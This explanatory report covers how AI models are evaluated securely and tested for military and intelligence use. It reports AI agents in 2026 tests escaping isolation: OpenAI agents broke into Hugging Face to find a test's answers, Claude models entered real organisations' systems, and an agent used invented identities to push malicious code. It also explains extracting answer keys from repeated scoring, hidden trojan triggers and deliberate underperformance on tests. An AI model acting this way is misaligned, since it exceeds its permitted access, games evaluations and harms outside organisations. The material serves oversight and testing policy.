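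Small disclosures add up when someone can repeat a test. A developer that saw only pass or fail results could find its model's exact score in ten runs if it could choose the pass mark each time, because each run could halve the number of scores still possible.

Two scores can also reveal the result on a single question. Suppose a model gets 402 of 600 questions right, and the evaluator drops one question and runs the test again on the remaining 599. If the model gives the same answers both times, a new total of 401 means it got the dropped question right, and 402 means it got it wrong.

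Percentages don't necessarily hide the difference, since the first score is 67.0% and the second is either 66.9% or 67.1%. Rounding to whole numbers would hide it here, because every score would become 67%. But rounding is not a reliable defence, because one question can change the published figure when a score is close to a rounding boundary.

Anyone who can submit answers directly could learn much more. Bricman (2023), in *Hashmarks*, points out that an attacker can change one answer and see whether the total goes down, which would show that the old answer was right. With four options per question, the attacker would need at most two more submissions for each question after the first full submission. If changing an answer from A to B lowers the total, the right answer is A, and if it raises the total, the right answer is B. If the total stays the same, the attacker tries C, and the right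 answer is C if the total rises and D if it doesn't. At that rate, 1,201 submissions would be enough to reconstruct the answer key of a 600-question test.

Evaluators can make this harder by limiting the number of runs and keeping the set of questions fixed. They can also add random noise to each score. Noise with a standard deviation of five questions would hide the effect of any one question fairly well. On a test with 600 questions, it would widen the margin of error around a score of 67% from about 3.8 points to only about 4.1. Evaluators would still have to limit the number of runs, because someone who repeated the test hundreds of times could average the noise away.

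The two sides must also stop hidden code from leaking secrets through the result. Such code might output the text of a question in place of the score. If the enclave releases only a whole number from 0 to 600, the result can leak almost nothing. Limiting the size of the result protects the weights better than the questions, since one page could hold several secret questions but not billions of weights.

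In the 2026 pilot, the model's responses went to AVERI and Google couldn't see them, so Google could not work out the prompts from them. But an evaluator who wants the developer to fix a problem still has to share a sanitised result, as the NNSA did with Anthropic.

### Publishing questions with hashed answers

In Bricman's own proposal, which needs no enclave, experts publish their questions openly but replace each correct answer with its hash. A developer puts the questions to its model, hashes the model's answers in the same way and checks whether the hashes match. The weights never leave the developer, and if the model answers wrongly, the developer doesn't learn the right answer.

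The experts have to agree on the answers without showing them to the person who compiles the benchmark, whom Bricman calls the auditor. Each expert sends the auditor questions with hashed answers. The auditor passes the questions to the other experts, who answer those they are confident about and return their own hashes. The auditor discards any question with too few answers or mismatched hashes. No one person holds the complete answer key in readable form.

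The answers must be short and exact, because changing even one letter changes the hash completely. The standard name of a chemical would work, but a paragraph about how to solve a laboratory problem would not. This rules out many of the questions that would show whether a model could really help an attacker.

The answers must also be hard to guess. Nobody can turn a good hash back into the answer, but an attacker can hash one guess after another until one matches. Bricman therefore recommends a deliberately slow hash function. He also mixes the question into each calculation, so the attacker has to start again for every question. At one second per hash, trying a million possible answers on one processor core would take about 12 days. On average, the attacker would find the answer in half that time.

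In Bricman's example, the hash takes about a minute. The table shows the longest time an attacker would need for one question at different speeds.

| Possible answers | One core, one second per hash | One core, one minute per hash | 1,000 cores, one minute per hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 seconds | 4 minutes | 1 minute |
| 10,000 | 2.8 hours | 7 days | 10 minutes |
| 1 million | 12 days | 1.9 years | 17 hours |
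| 1 billion | 32 years | 1,900 years | 1.9 years |

Multiple-choice questions are unsuitable for hashing because there are so few possible answers to try. If the answers to WMDP's 3,668 four-option questions had been hashed, one processor core could have recovered all of them in about ten days, even if each hash took a minute to compute.

AI models make guessing easier. A model that rarely gives the right answer on its first try may still include it among its 100 most likely answers, and an attacker could check those in 100 minutes. Bricman replies that such a model arguably had some of the knowledge already. That is a fair point, but the hashes would also let the attacker confirm which answer is correct, which could save a lot of laboratory work. The protection will weaken as models improve, and the experts can't withdraw hashes that people have already downloaded.

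The questions remain public, so the method is unsuitable if they are classified. Publishing them could also draw attention to dangerous subjects. Bricman considers adding many harmless questions as false leads, but these would make the score less informative. If only a tenth of the questions were dangerous, a model could score 90% without answering any of the dangerous ones.

Finally, the developer scores its own model and could lie about the result. Bricman hopes that zero-knowledge proofs will eventually solve this by showing that a particular model got a particular score without revealing its weights. In 2023 he thought the tools were still at an early stage. Until they are ready, hashed benchmarks are useful mainly to developers who honestly want to know what their models can do.

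### Verified tests between rival states

Two rival governments might want to show each other that their new models lack some dangerous ability, without revealing how the models work. Commercial enclaves are poorly suited to this because a state would have to trust its rival not to tamper with machines in the rival's buildings. It might also have to trust chips from a company under the rival's jurisdiction.

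In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose hardware to deal with both problems. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, which could monitor everything that entered or left the chip. If somebody tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip. The second processor could certify that a model had scored below an agreed limit on a test without releasing the model or its answers.

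To earn both sides' trust, the designers would publish the plans and source code. Experts from each state would review them and take apart some of the devices to check that they matched the plans. The states would also have to monitor the factories. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of this is feasible, but they expect that developing a high standard of physical security will take several years.

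Better hardware would not improve the tests themselves. A state could train a model to do badly on them on purpose, and Petrie and colleagues call preventing this a very difficult open problem. The hardware also couldn't reveal whether someone was looking for software flaws to repair or to exploit.

A certified low score would apply only to the model inside the device, so a government could keep a stronger model in a secret data centre. Petrie and colleagues therefore want an international register of powerful AI chips, and would combine the hardware with inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. They think even a few prototypes could be useful for trial evaluations between states.

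## How are AI systems for military and intelligence use tested?

Armed forces usually test a new system in two stages. In developmental testing, engineers look for faults and check that the system meets its specifications. In operational testing, which comes next, ordinary troops use it in realistic conditions. A system can pass the first stage and fail the second. For example, a drone might recognise 95% of the vehicles in a set of test pictures, as its contract requires, but be of little use to a platoon that has to spend ten minutes restarting it whenever it loses its radio signal. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from an American watchdog group, calls operational testing especially important for this reason.

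The two-stage sequence suits equipment that is finished before troops receive it. Software keeps changing, so testers do better to join a project early, test repeatedly and collect users' opinions as they go. They can also use a digital twin, a computer model that engineers keep matched to the real system. In December 2025 GAO found that the Pentagon's test policies were only partly consistent with these practices.

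### American rules for autonomous weapons

The main U.S. rule on weapons that choose their own targets is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). The department first issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The current text defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only targets an operator has selected.

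Both kinds of weapon must go through realistic developmental and operational testing. The tests must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will work against an enemy who adapts and uses countermeasures. The weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or ask the operator what to do. Testers must also look for unexpected behaviour, check that the weapon can survive cyberattacks, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data.

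The directive calls for the risk of unintended attacks to fall to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still does its job. It sets no maximum failure rate, so officials must decide what is acceptable for each system. Some vagueness is hard to avoid, because safety has to be weighed against the weapon's usefulness. But it means that two autonomous weapons could both pass even if one was tested much more strictly than the other.

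Some autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. Several kinds are exempt, including supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms or intended targets change substantially. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases, but the waiver doesn't cover testing.

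The directive covers only weapons and excludes autonomous cyber capabilities. Software that analyses pictures and recommends targets to a human may therefore fall outside it, unless it counts as part of a weapon system. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. That seems reasonable for testing purposes, because a wrong recommendation, like a faulty missile, can kill the wrong people.

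In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by about September 3, and to review it every year. As of early December, the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive or which weapons have gone through the review. Outsiders therefore can't tell how strict the testing is in practice.

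### The British rules

Britain's equivalent is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936. It applies to every defence project that includes AI, from weapons to programs that order spare parts. Actions marked "must" are compulsory, and those marked "should" are recommended practice. Each defence organisation has a Responsible AI Senior Officer to help put the rules into effect.

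The UK Ministry of Defence declines to list acceptable and unacceptable systems. It reasons that compliance depends on how a system performs its task, so two target-recognition programs with the same purpose could get different verdicts. This avoids banning a useful idea because of one bad design, but it leaves a lot to the judgment of each project team. The ministry has had a panel of outside experts to advise it on AI ethics since 2021, according to its *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

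The cover note to JSP 936 describes the rules as an ideal end state, because many of the tools that teams need to meet them were still in development. A team that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply later. A British system could therefore enter service in line with JSP 936 without having passed every check in the document.

A system that did well in testing can still fail six months later, and the rules continue to apply after it enters service. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* explains that teams must monitor performance "at an appropriate rate" and renew their assurance whenever they modify a model.

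### Why learning systems are hard to test

The first difficulty is the number of situations a system might encounter. Suppose testers want to check a drone's target recognition in 5 kinds of weather, at 4 times of day and over 6 types of terrain. They also want to try 10 types of vehicle, 4 kinds of camouflage, 8 viewing angles, 3 levels of radio jamming and 5 altitudes. That makes 576,000 combinations. At 20 trials a day, testing each combination once would take about 79 years.

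Testers have always faced more combinations of conditions than they can try, so they test a sample. Covering every pair of conditions at least once, such as fog with a tank or dusk with a truck, would take at least 80 trials, and covering every set of three would take at least 480. Sampling works well for a machine such as an engine. If an engine runs properly at −10°C and at 30°C, engineers can be fairly sure that it will run at 15°C, because they understand the physics in between.

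That reasoning is less safe for software that has learned from examples. An image recogniser may rely on some feature of its training pictures that nobody noticed, such as the kind of road that tanks were usually parked on. It could then succeed in both conditions the testers tried and fail in one between them. Testers can search for such failures deliberately instead of sampling conditions evenly. Simulation lets them try far more combinations, but they still can't be sure of finding every failure.

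The second difficulty is that each update may invalidate earlier test results. The American directive divides a weapon's operation into distinct states, such as searching for a target or returning to base. After an update, testers check that critical safety features haven't degraded, and they test any new state separately. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test. This approach makes sense for conventional software, where an engineer can identify the lines that changed, but retraining a neural network can change how it behaves in every state without creating a new one.

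The workload soon becomes unmanageable if testers repeat all their trials for each new version. They need about 300 trials without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than 1% of the time. If a new version arrives every 30 days, that means ten trials a day indefinitely, and only for one set of conditions. In practice, testers would probably run a large automated test on each version and save live trials for versions that behave differently. They would depend heavily on the automated test to detect the difference.

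### An AI pilot in a real fighter

The X-62A shows how careful testers can move a learning system from simulation to flight. It is a two-seat F-16 modified so that experimental software can fly it. The US Air Force Test Pilot School operates it at Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used it in its Air Combat Evolution programme to test whether AI could handle a dogfight, in which fighters manoeuvre at close range to get into position to shoot.

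DARPA first tested AI pilots in simulation. In August 2020 eight teams entered them in a virtual tournament, and the winner beat an experienced human F-16 pilot by five fights to none. The software was always given its opponent's exact position, which a real pilot doesn't have. It also often made head-on attacks that would be too dangerous in peacetime training. The result showed that a program could learn to win this game, but it was weak evidence that one could fly a real aircraft.

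AI pilots first flew the X-62A in December 2022. The aircraft was real, but its opponents and weapons were simulated, so there was nothing to collide with. DARPA reported no major problems but found some differences from the simulated results. The AI first faced a real F-16 with a human pilot in September 2023. It started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to head-on passes, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

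Two human pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off, though DARPA says they never had to during the dogfights. If 1,200 miles per hour was the combined speed of the two aircraft, they would have covered those last 2,000 feet in just over a second. That leaves a human very little time to react, so such a test can't rely on the pilots alone for safety. The aircraft's computers monitored fixed limits, and any breach would return control to the crew. The AI also had to follow the Air Force's training rules, including those on safe distance.

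The team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. This is strong evidence that engineers can change an AI pilot quickly and keep testing it safely, but much weaker evidence that the pilot is reliable. Even 21 flawless flights by a single version would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 13% per flight, and here the software kept changing. The flights also didn't include an enemy trying to jam the aircraft's sensors or deceive its software.

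### How testers hide a trial

All these X-62A flights took place in the open air, where foreign observers might watch them. That exposure is acceptable for a research project whose results DARPA wanted to announce, but less so for a weapon meant for use in war.

The most thorough way to hide a trial is to run it in a simulator, which gives off no radar signals for an eavesdropper to record. A simulator can also include far more enemy missiles and aircraft than any test range could assemble. For the F-35 fighter, the US Navy built the Joint Simulation Environment at Patuxent River in Maryland, where pilots sit in replica cockpits and fly against simulated enemy aircraft and air defences. The simulator runs the aircraft's real mission software. The F-35's operational test included 64 trials there, completed in September 2023.

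The Joint Simulation Environment was slow to build, and the Pentagon couldn't finish the F-35's operational test without it. The Pentagon approved full-rate production in March 2024, more than four years later than first planned. By then hundreds of the aircraft were already in service, so for most users the test came after deployment.

Testers can also put real equipment in a shielded chamber. The walls absorb radio waves and keep signals from getting in or out. Some chambers, including one at Edwards Air Force Base, are big enough for a whole aircraft. Crews can switch on a jammer or radar and measure what it does without the signal escaping. But the aircraft can't fly, so testers can't use a chamber to test how an AI pilot responds to terrain, weather or an opponent's manoeuvres.

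Armed forces keep some settings for war, including radar and communications settings that would lose much of their value if an enemy learned of them beforehand. In the United States, these are called "wartime reserve modes". Forces may practise with ordinary settings and save the reserved ones for combat. With AI, a reserved mode could be a separately trained version of the model that has never controlled a real aircraft. A recognition system trained only on peacetime signals might also fail to recognise a friendly radar in its wartime mode.

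If a force tests a weapon only in simulation, the results are only as reliable as the simulator. Suppose the weapon succeeds in 950 of 1,000 simulated missions. The margin of error around that 95% is only about 1.4 percentage points, but it accounts for chance, not for mistakes in the simulator. If intelligence officers have underestimated an enemy radar, all 1,000 missions will be too easy in the same way. Such a mistake could affect an AI trained in the simulator more than a human pilot, because the AI may have learned to exploit it.

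A few live trials can help check the simulator, but they reliably reveal only large errors. Suppose the simulator puts the weapon's success rate at 95%, but the true rate is 85%. Testers fly 20 live missions and decide to distrust the simulator if 16 or fewer succeed, which would happen less than 2% of the time if its estimate were correct. This test would expose the error only about a third of the time. Testers are also limited to conditions they are willing to show an observer, which may be the least important ones.

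### Who checks the results

The people who develop a weapon have reasons to call it ready, so an independent check is valuable, particularly when the public can't see the evidence. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, provides that check. For major programmes, it approves the operational test plans and judges the results. Under Directive 3000.09, it also oversees test standards for autonomous weapons and decides what further testing their updates need.

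In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts that reduced the Pentagon's testing-oversight office from 94 staff to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025). Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) adds that one senior leader would also remain. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant work that the law didn't require and that slowed weapons delivery.

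Hegseth expected the cut to the Pentagon's test office to save $300 million a year. Two Democratic lawmakers called it "dangerous", according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025). Former officials were more divided. Some told Defense One that the office's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer, since the armed services would still run their own tests. Others, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, thought weapons might reach troops sooner but without a critical independent check.

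A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) described what had happened since. The table gives the auditors' count of authorised civilian posts, which differs slightly from the number of people employed.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
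| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The office had regained some posts by January 2026, mostly in space and cyber. Land warfare still had only about a quarter of its former posts, which could hamper testing of AI in ground vehicles.

The office also oversees fewer weapons programmes. Its list shrank from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, and GAO notes that several factors contributed to this. Even so, the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about three before the cut to nearly four in January 2026, assuming the list stayed at 173.

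Staff told GAO that they had been assigned more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They feared that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. A halt to work on a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months, and the loss of secure workspace made classified programmes harder to oversee. The workload figures support the staff's case for more people, although staff of a shrinking office have an interest in making that case.

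Many new weapons now bypass the office through the Pentagon's "middle tier", a faster way to buy equipment that skips some of the usual steps. Defense News reported that in February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts, although Congress had provided $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of them. GAO's interviewees worried that the armed services could use the fast route to avoid some operational tests. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons however they are bought, but someone still has to check that the testing was done.

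A new organisation may take over much of the testing of drones and other robots. In September 2026 Hegseth created Project Agincourt, which is meant to lead to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, one small Pentagon office is expected to handle developmental testing, and a military task force to handle operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate proposal would give a similar command its own authority to run operational tests. Soldiers who will depend on a robot have good reason to test it honestly, but the command would also be under pressure to field robots quickly, so an outside check would matter more.

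According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the project's leaders say the military will decide which systems to buy in large numbers based on their performance in competitions, exercises and combat. Combat may reveal faults that no range or simulator could, but it is a poor substitute for testing before deployment because those faults can harm soldiers and bystanders. Accidents can also happen in trials, but testers can clear people from the area first.

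### What an intelligence service can measure

An army usually finds out whether a missile hit its target, but an intelligence service may never learn whether a report was right. If a program concludes from satellite pictures that a factory is making missiles, the factory's owners won't confirm it. Some answers come only years later, and an enemy may have set up decoys to make the wrong answer look right.

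Testers therefore often use the judgment of experienced analysts as the answer key. Suppose two analysts label each picture independently, and each is right 90% of the time on a yes-or-no question. They will agree on 82% of pictures, and about 99% of the agreed labels will be correct. But an answer key made only from agreed labels leaves out the 18% of pictures that the analysts found difficult, where a good program would be most useful. The analysts' errors also aren't independent if a decoy fools them both, and a program that correctly identifies the decoy will then be marked wrong.

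What a program misses is particularly hard to measure. Suppose a tool searches 100,000 intercepted messages and flags 500. Analysts read all 500 and find that 400 are relevant, so 80% of the flags are correct. They still don't know how many of the 99,500 unread messages are relevant.

To estimate that, the analysts could read 2,000 of the unflagged messages, chosen at random. If they find four relevant ones, the best estimate is that the tool missed about 200 in total and caught about two-thirds of the relevant messages. Because four is a small number, the true figure for missed messages could plausibly be anywhere from about 50 to 500, so the tool could have caught between 44% and 88%. Reading four times as many messages would roughly halve the uncertainty, but would take analysts away from their normal work.

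Good labels are expensive even when labellers can see the answer in the image. In 2024 the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite pictures, announced a contract worth up to $708 million to label images for training and testing AI. The same year it began a pilot scheme to accredit computer vision models for its field. It wanted a standard evaluation framework so that users could rely on one assessment instead of each inventing their own. Accreditation helps users choose between models, but it is weaker evidence of how a model will perform in a region or season that the test images didn't include.

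The data usually can't leave the service's buildings, which makes it hard for the supplier to fix faults. If a translation tool keeps misreading one group's slang, for example, the testers can't send the supplier the intercepted messages. They can invent messages that use the same kind of slang, and send those if the tool gets them wrong too. Otherwise, the supplier learns only that the tool sometimes fails on material the supplier isn't allowed to see.

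New Pentagon rules for AI programming tools, in force since September 2026, show how a government can restrict what suppliers learn. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* explains that staff may not enter non-public code or documents into a generative AI tool unless it runs on the department's own systems. Suppliers of approved tools must guarantee that they won't share staff prompts or use them to train outside models, and officials must be able to audit the tools. These rules are for software development, but the same conditions would suit a test of an intelligence tool.

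The supplier may also want to keep secrets from the service, including how the product works. In *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (2024), Rosamund Powell and Marion Oswald of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, proposed that suppliers fill in a standard "system card". It would cover legal, ethical and security matters, the product's performance and where its components came from. An agency could then check the most important claims on its own data.

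A card depends on an honest and well-informed supplier, and a small agency may lack the staff to check it. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026), a later report from the same institute, discusses how to develop a British market for such checks. An outside assurance firm would spread scarce expertise across several agencies, but its staff would need security clearances, and more people would know the secrets.

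### Searching for hidden triggers

A supplier's model could also have been sabotaged. Someone who tampers with the training can insert a trojan, a hidden response to a particular trigger. For example, a model might recognise military vehicles correctly in every test but label a tank as a bus whenever the tank has a certain yellow square painted on its roof. An ordinary test won't find this because the testers don't know the trigger, and a high score may falsely reassure them.

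IARPA began a programme called TrojAI in 2019 to develop ways of detecting AI models that contain trojans. NIST ran the tests. It gave competing teams sets of models, some clean and some with trojans, to use in developing detectors, then tested the detectors on models the teams hadn't seen. Each detector had to give the probability that a given model contained a trojan.

The scoring penalised false confidence. If p is the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer, the penalty for one model is:

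penalty = −ln(p)

A detector that always answers 50% gets an average penalty of 0.69. The programme's target was half that, about 0.35, which is the penalty for always giving the correct answer a probability of 71%. Giving the correct answer a probability of only 1% in a single case brings a penalty of 4.6, which can sharply raise a low average.

The teams mainly either looked for unusual patterns in the model's weights or searched for a small change to the input that would make the model switch its answer, as a trigger does. The best detectors reached the target on several sets of image classifiers, which shows that hidden triggers can leave detectable traces.

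An intelligence service would have a harder task than TrojAI's teams, which had many example models made in much the same way as those in the test. A buyer usually has one suspect model and no matching collection of clean and sabotaged ones. There is also far more to search, because a trigger for a language model could be almost any phrase or subject. About half the models in the programme's standard test sets contained trojans, whereas sabotage among commercial products is presumably rare. If one model in 1,000 had a trojan, a detector that was right 90% of the time would raise about 100 false alarms for each real case. A clean result from such a detector is useful supporting evidence, but it can't replace control over who trained the model and on what data.

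### What Memorandum 11 asks for

Since June 2026 the Pentagon and the American intelligence agencies have had a common policy on adopting AI, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification of the AI they adopt, and does not exempt tools unrelated to weapons.

The four qualities can be illustrated with a tool that sorts intercepted messages:

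- **Reliability:** it performs as required, without failure, under given conditions. Testers can count how many messages it sorts correctly.
- **Robustness:** it maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including ones outside its intended use. Testers can try poor recordings or an unfamiliar dialect.
- **Steerability:** its developers can shape its internal behaviour towards a given set of objectives. Testers can change the instructions and see whether the tool's priorities change.
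- **Controllability:** people can monitor what it does and take corrective action. Testers can introduce a fault and time how long the staff take to notice and stop it.

Steerability is the hardest property to test because it depends on how the system works internally. A tool might follow its new instructions in every trial for reasons that wouldn't hold outside the tests. The memorandum sets no pass mark for any of the four properties. It requires the Pentagon, the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard test methods within 120 days, by about October 3, 2026. Two White House officials will review the methods, some of which may be classified.

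The memorandum also calls for an AI test range for national security uses, if Congress provides the money. A shared range could spare each agency from having to pay for its own realistic test data. Agencies also had 120 days to begin exchanging data and models across their secure networks, which would let one agency test a model that another had already examined.

Companies must not be able to disable a system that the military depends on, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. This rule is meant to keep suppliers from switching off a tool in wartime, but it should also help testers. If the government enforces it, the military will keep using the version they tested until officials approve a new one.

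But the memorandum also tells agencies to adopt the most advanced models rapidly and close the gap between what the public and government staff can use. Each new model needs testing, so unless much of the testing is automatic, agencies will have to choose between long tests and recent models, and the memorandum doesn't say which should take priority.

### What auditors found inside the Pentagon

The best recent evidence of how the Pentagon follows its own rules is GAO's October 2026 audit of "responsible AI", the department's name for its approach to safe and trustworthy systems. The department had reported 378 uses of AI as of February, and the auditors surveyed officials about ten of them, including automatic target recognition.

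Most of the ten teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the department's principles, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Six had identified risks in using their system in an operational environment. Four said their requirements were not aligned with the principles. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in service.

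Some of these projects were at an early stage, so their teams may not yet have planned for monitoring. The ten also came from selected parts of the department, so we can't conclude that 30% of all 378 uses have the same gap. A team that reports a risk may simply have tested more thoroughly than one that reports none. The answers about monitoring are still worrying, because a learning system's test results go out of date.

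The department had planned 64 pieces of work to put its principles into practice, and 29 were unfinished in April 2026, Military Times reported. The division responsible for them had filled three of its ten posts. A council meant to help different parts of the military share solutions didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials from four organisations said they had problems during this time that more collaboration could have eased. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and deal with the staff shortage, but had done neither by October 22.

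In January 2026 Hegseth defended moving quickly, saying that the risks of being too slow outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment". Delay can leave troops fighting with worse equipment while a better system waits for approval. But Owen Daniels, the Georgetown researcher, argues that responsible AI should be considered the same as AI that works in operations. His argument holds at least for testing, because users need to know if a target recogniser fails in fog, however urgently they want it.

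In a separate audit, GAO found that the Pentagon and three other government agencies weren't prepared to collect lessons from buying AI, because their policies didn't require it. Those lessons could include which testing requirements to put in a contract. A team that discovered too late that its supplier wouldn't provide the data needed for a test might therefore have no regular way to warn the next team.

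## Can the test itself cause harm?

A test can hurt people who have nothing to do with it. In 2026, AI agents (models that use tools and work through long tasks with little supervision) broke into real companies during developers' tests. A year earlier, one US Navy drone boat crashed over the deck of another during a trial. Testers also collect dangerous material that someone could steal.

### Agents that attacked real companies

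In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype (OpenAI, 2026), and OpenAI had reduced their tendency to refuse such work. It had meant to isolate the test, but the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to find the test's answers.

Hugging Face published *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew whose agents were responsible. The disclosure describes more than 17,000 recorded events. The agents reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models and datasets. The company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside investigators. OpenAI later found that the agents had also got into four accounts on other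 services.

OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure the most its models could do. When Hugging Face's staff asked commercial models to help analyse the attack, those models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish defenders from attackers. This delayed the staff, who used an open-weight model on their own computers instead.

A monitor is of little use unless someone is prepared to halt an expensive test on uncertain evidence. On June 27, a monitoring tool warned OpenAI of suspicious activity by agents, but the staff on duty decided that the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

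In August OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that the upcoming Astra model might have critical cyber abilities. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold after the two weeks. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which raised the computing cost of the monitored activity by an estimated 20%. By November it was training frontier models without live internet access and had held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

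California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack on November 16. Attorney General Rob Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

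The June warning seems to help the state's case. OpenAI can answer that it had tried to isolate the test and that nothing quite like the attack had happened before. No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK published *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000. That is a very small sum for OpenAI, and a court order about how it may run tests could matter far more.

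OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cyber test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, the earliest in April, in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the outside company that provided the test environment. In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact by July 30 had noticed the break-in.

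The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a developer that made 10,000 independent runs would have about a 35% chance of at least one break-in. But the runs weren't independent. Four of the six came from the same exercise, in which the fictional target shared its name with a real website, so the risk of a break-in can depend more on one badly designed test than on the average rate.

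On July 28, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. According to its *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs had taken 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused. UK AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

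The three organisations made different mistakes. OpenAI's isolation failed, Anthropic wrongly believed that its test was isolated, and UK AISI had deliberately left internet access on. Stronger isolation might have stopped OpenAI's agents, but UK AISI would first have had to decide that its test needed isolation at all.

### Accidents in field trials

In July 2025 the US Navy was testing autonomous boats off California when one stalled. While officials worked on the software fault, a second boat hit it from the side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water, according to Reuters. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the boats. Weeks earlier, in a separate test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water.

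OECD's *US Navy's Autonomous Drone Fleet Faces AI Failures and Accidents During Testing* (2025) classes these accidents as AI malfunctions, but TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) also mentions communication failures and human error as causes.

The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which had bought technology for the tests, paused a contract with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. The Navy programme also had leaders dismissed and was under Pentagon scrutiny, according to DroneXL (2025). The Pentagon still remained committed to the billion-dollar effort.

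Test ranges have long-established ways to keep people safe. Staff clear people and traffic from an exclusion zone around the trial. They can send an abort command that stops the vehicle, and a person can often take over the controls.

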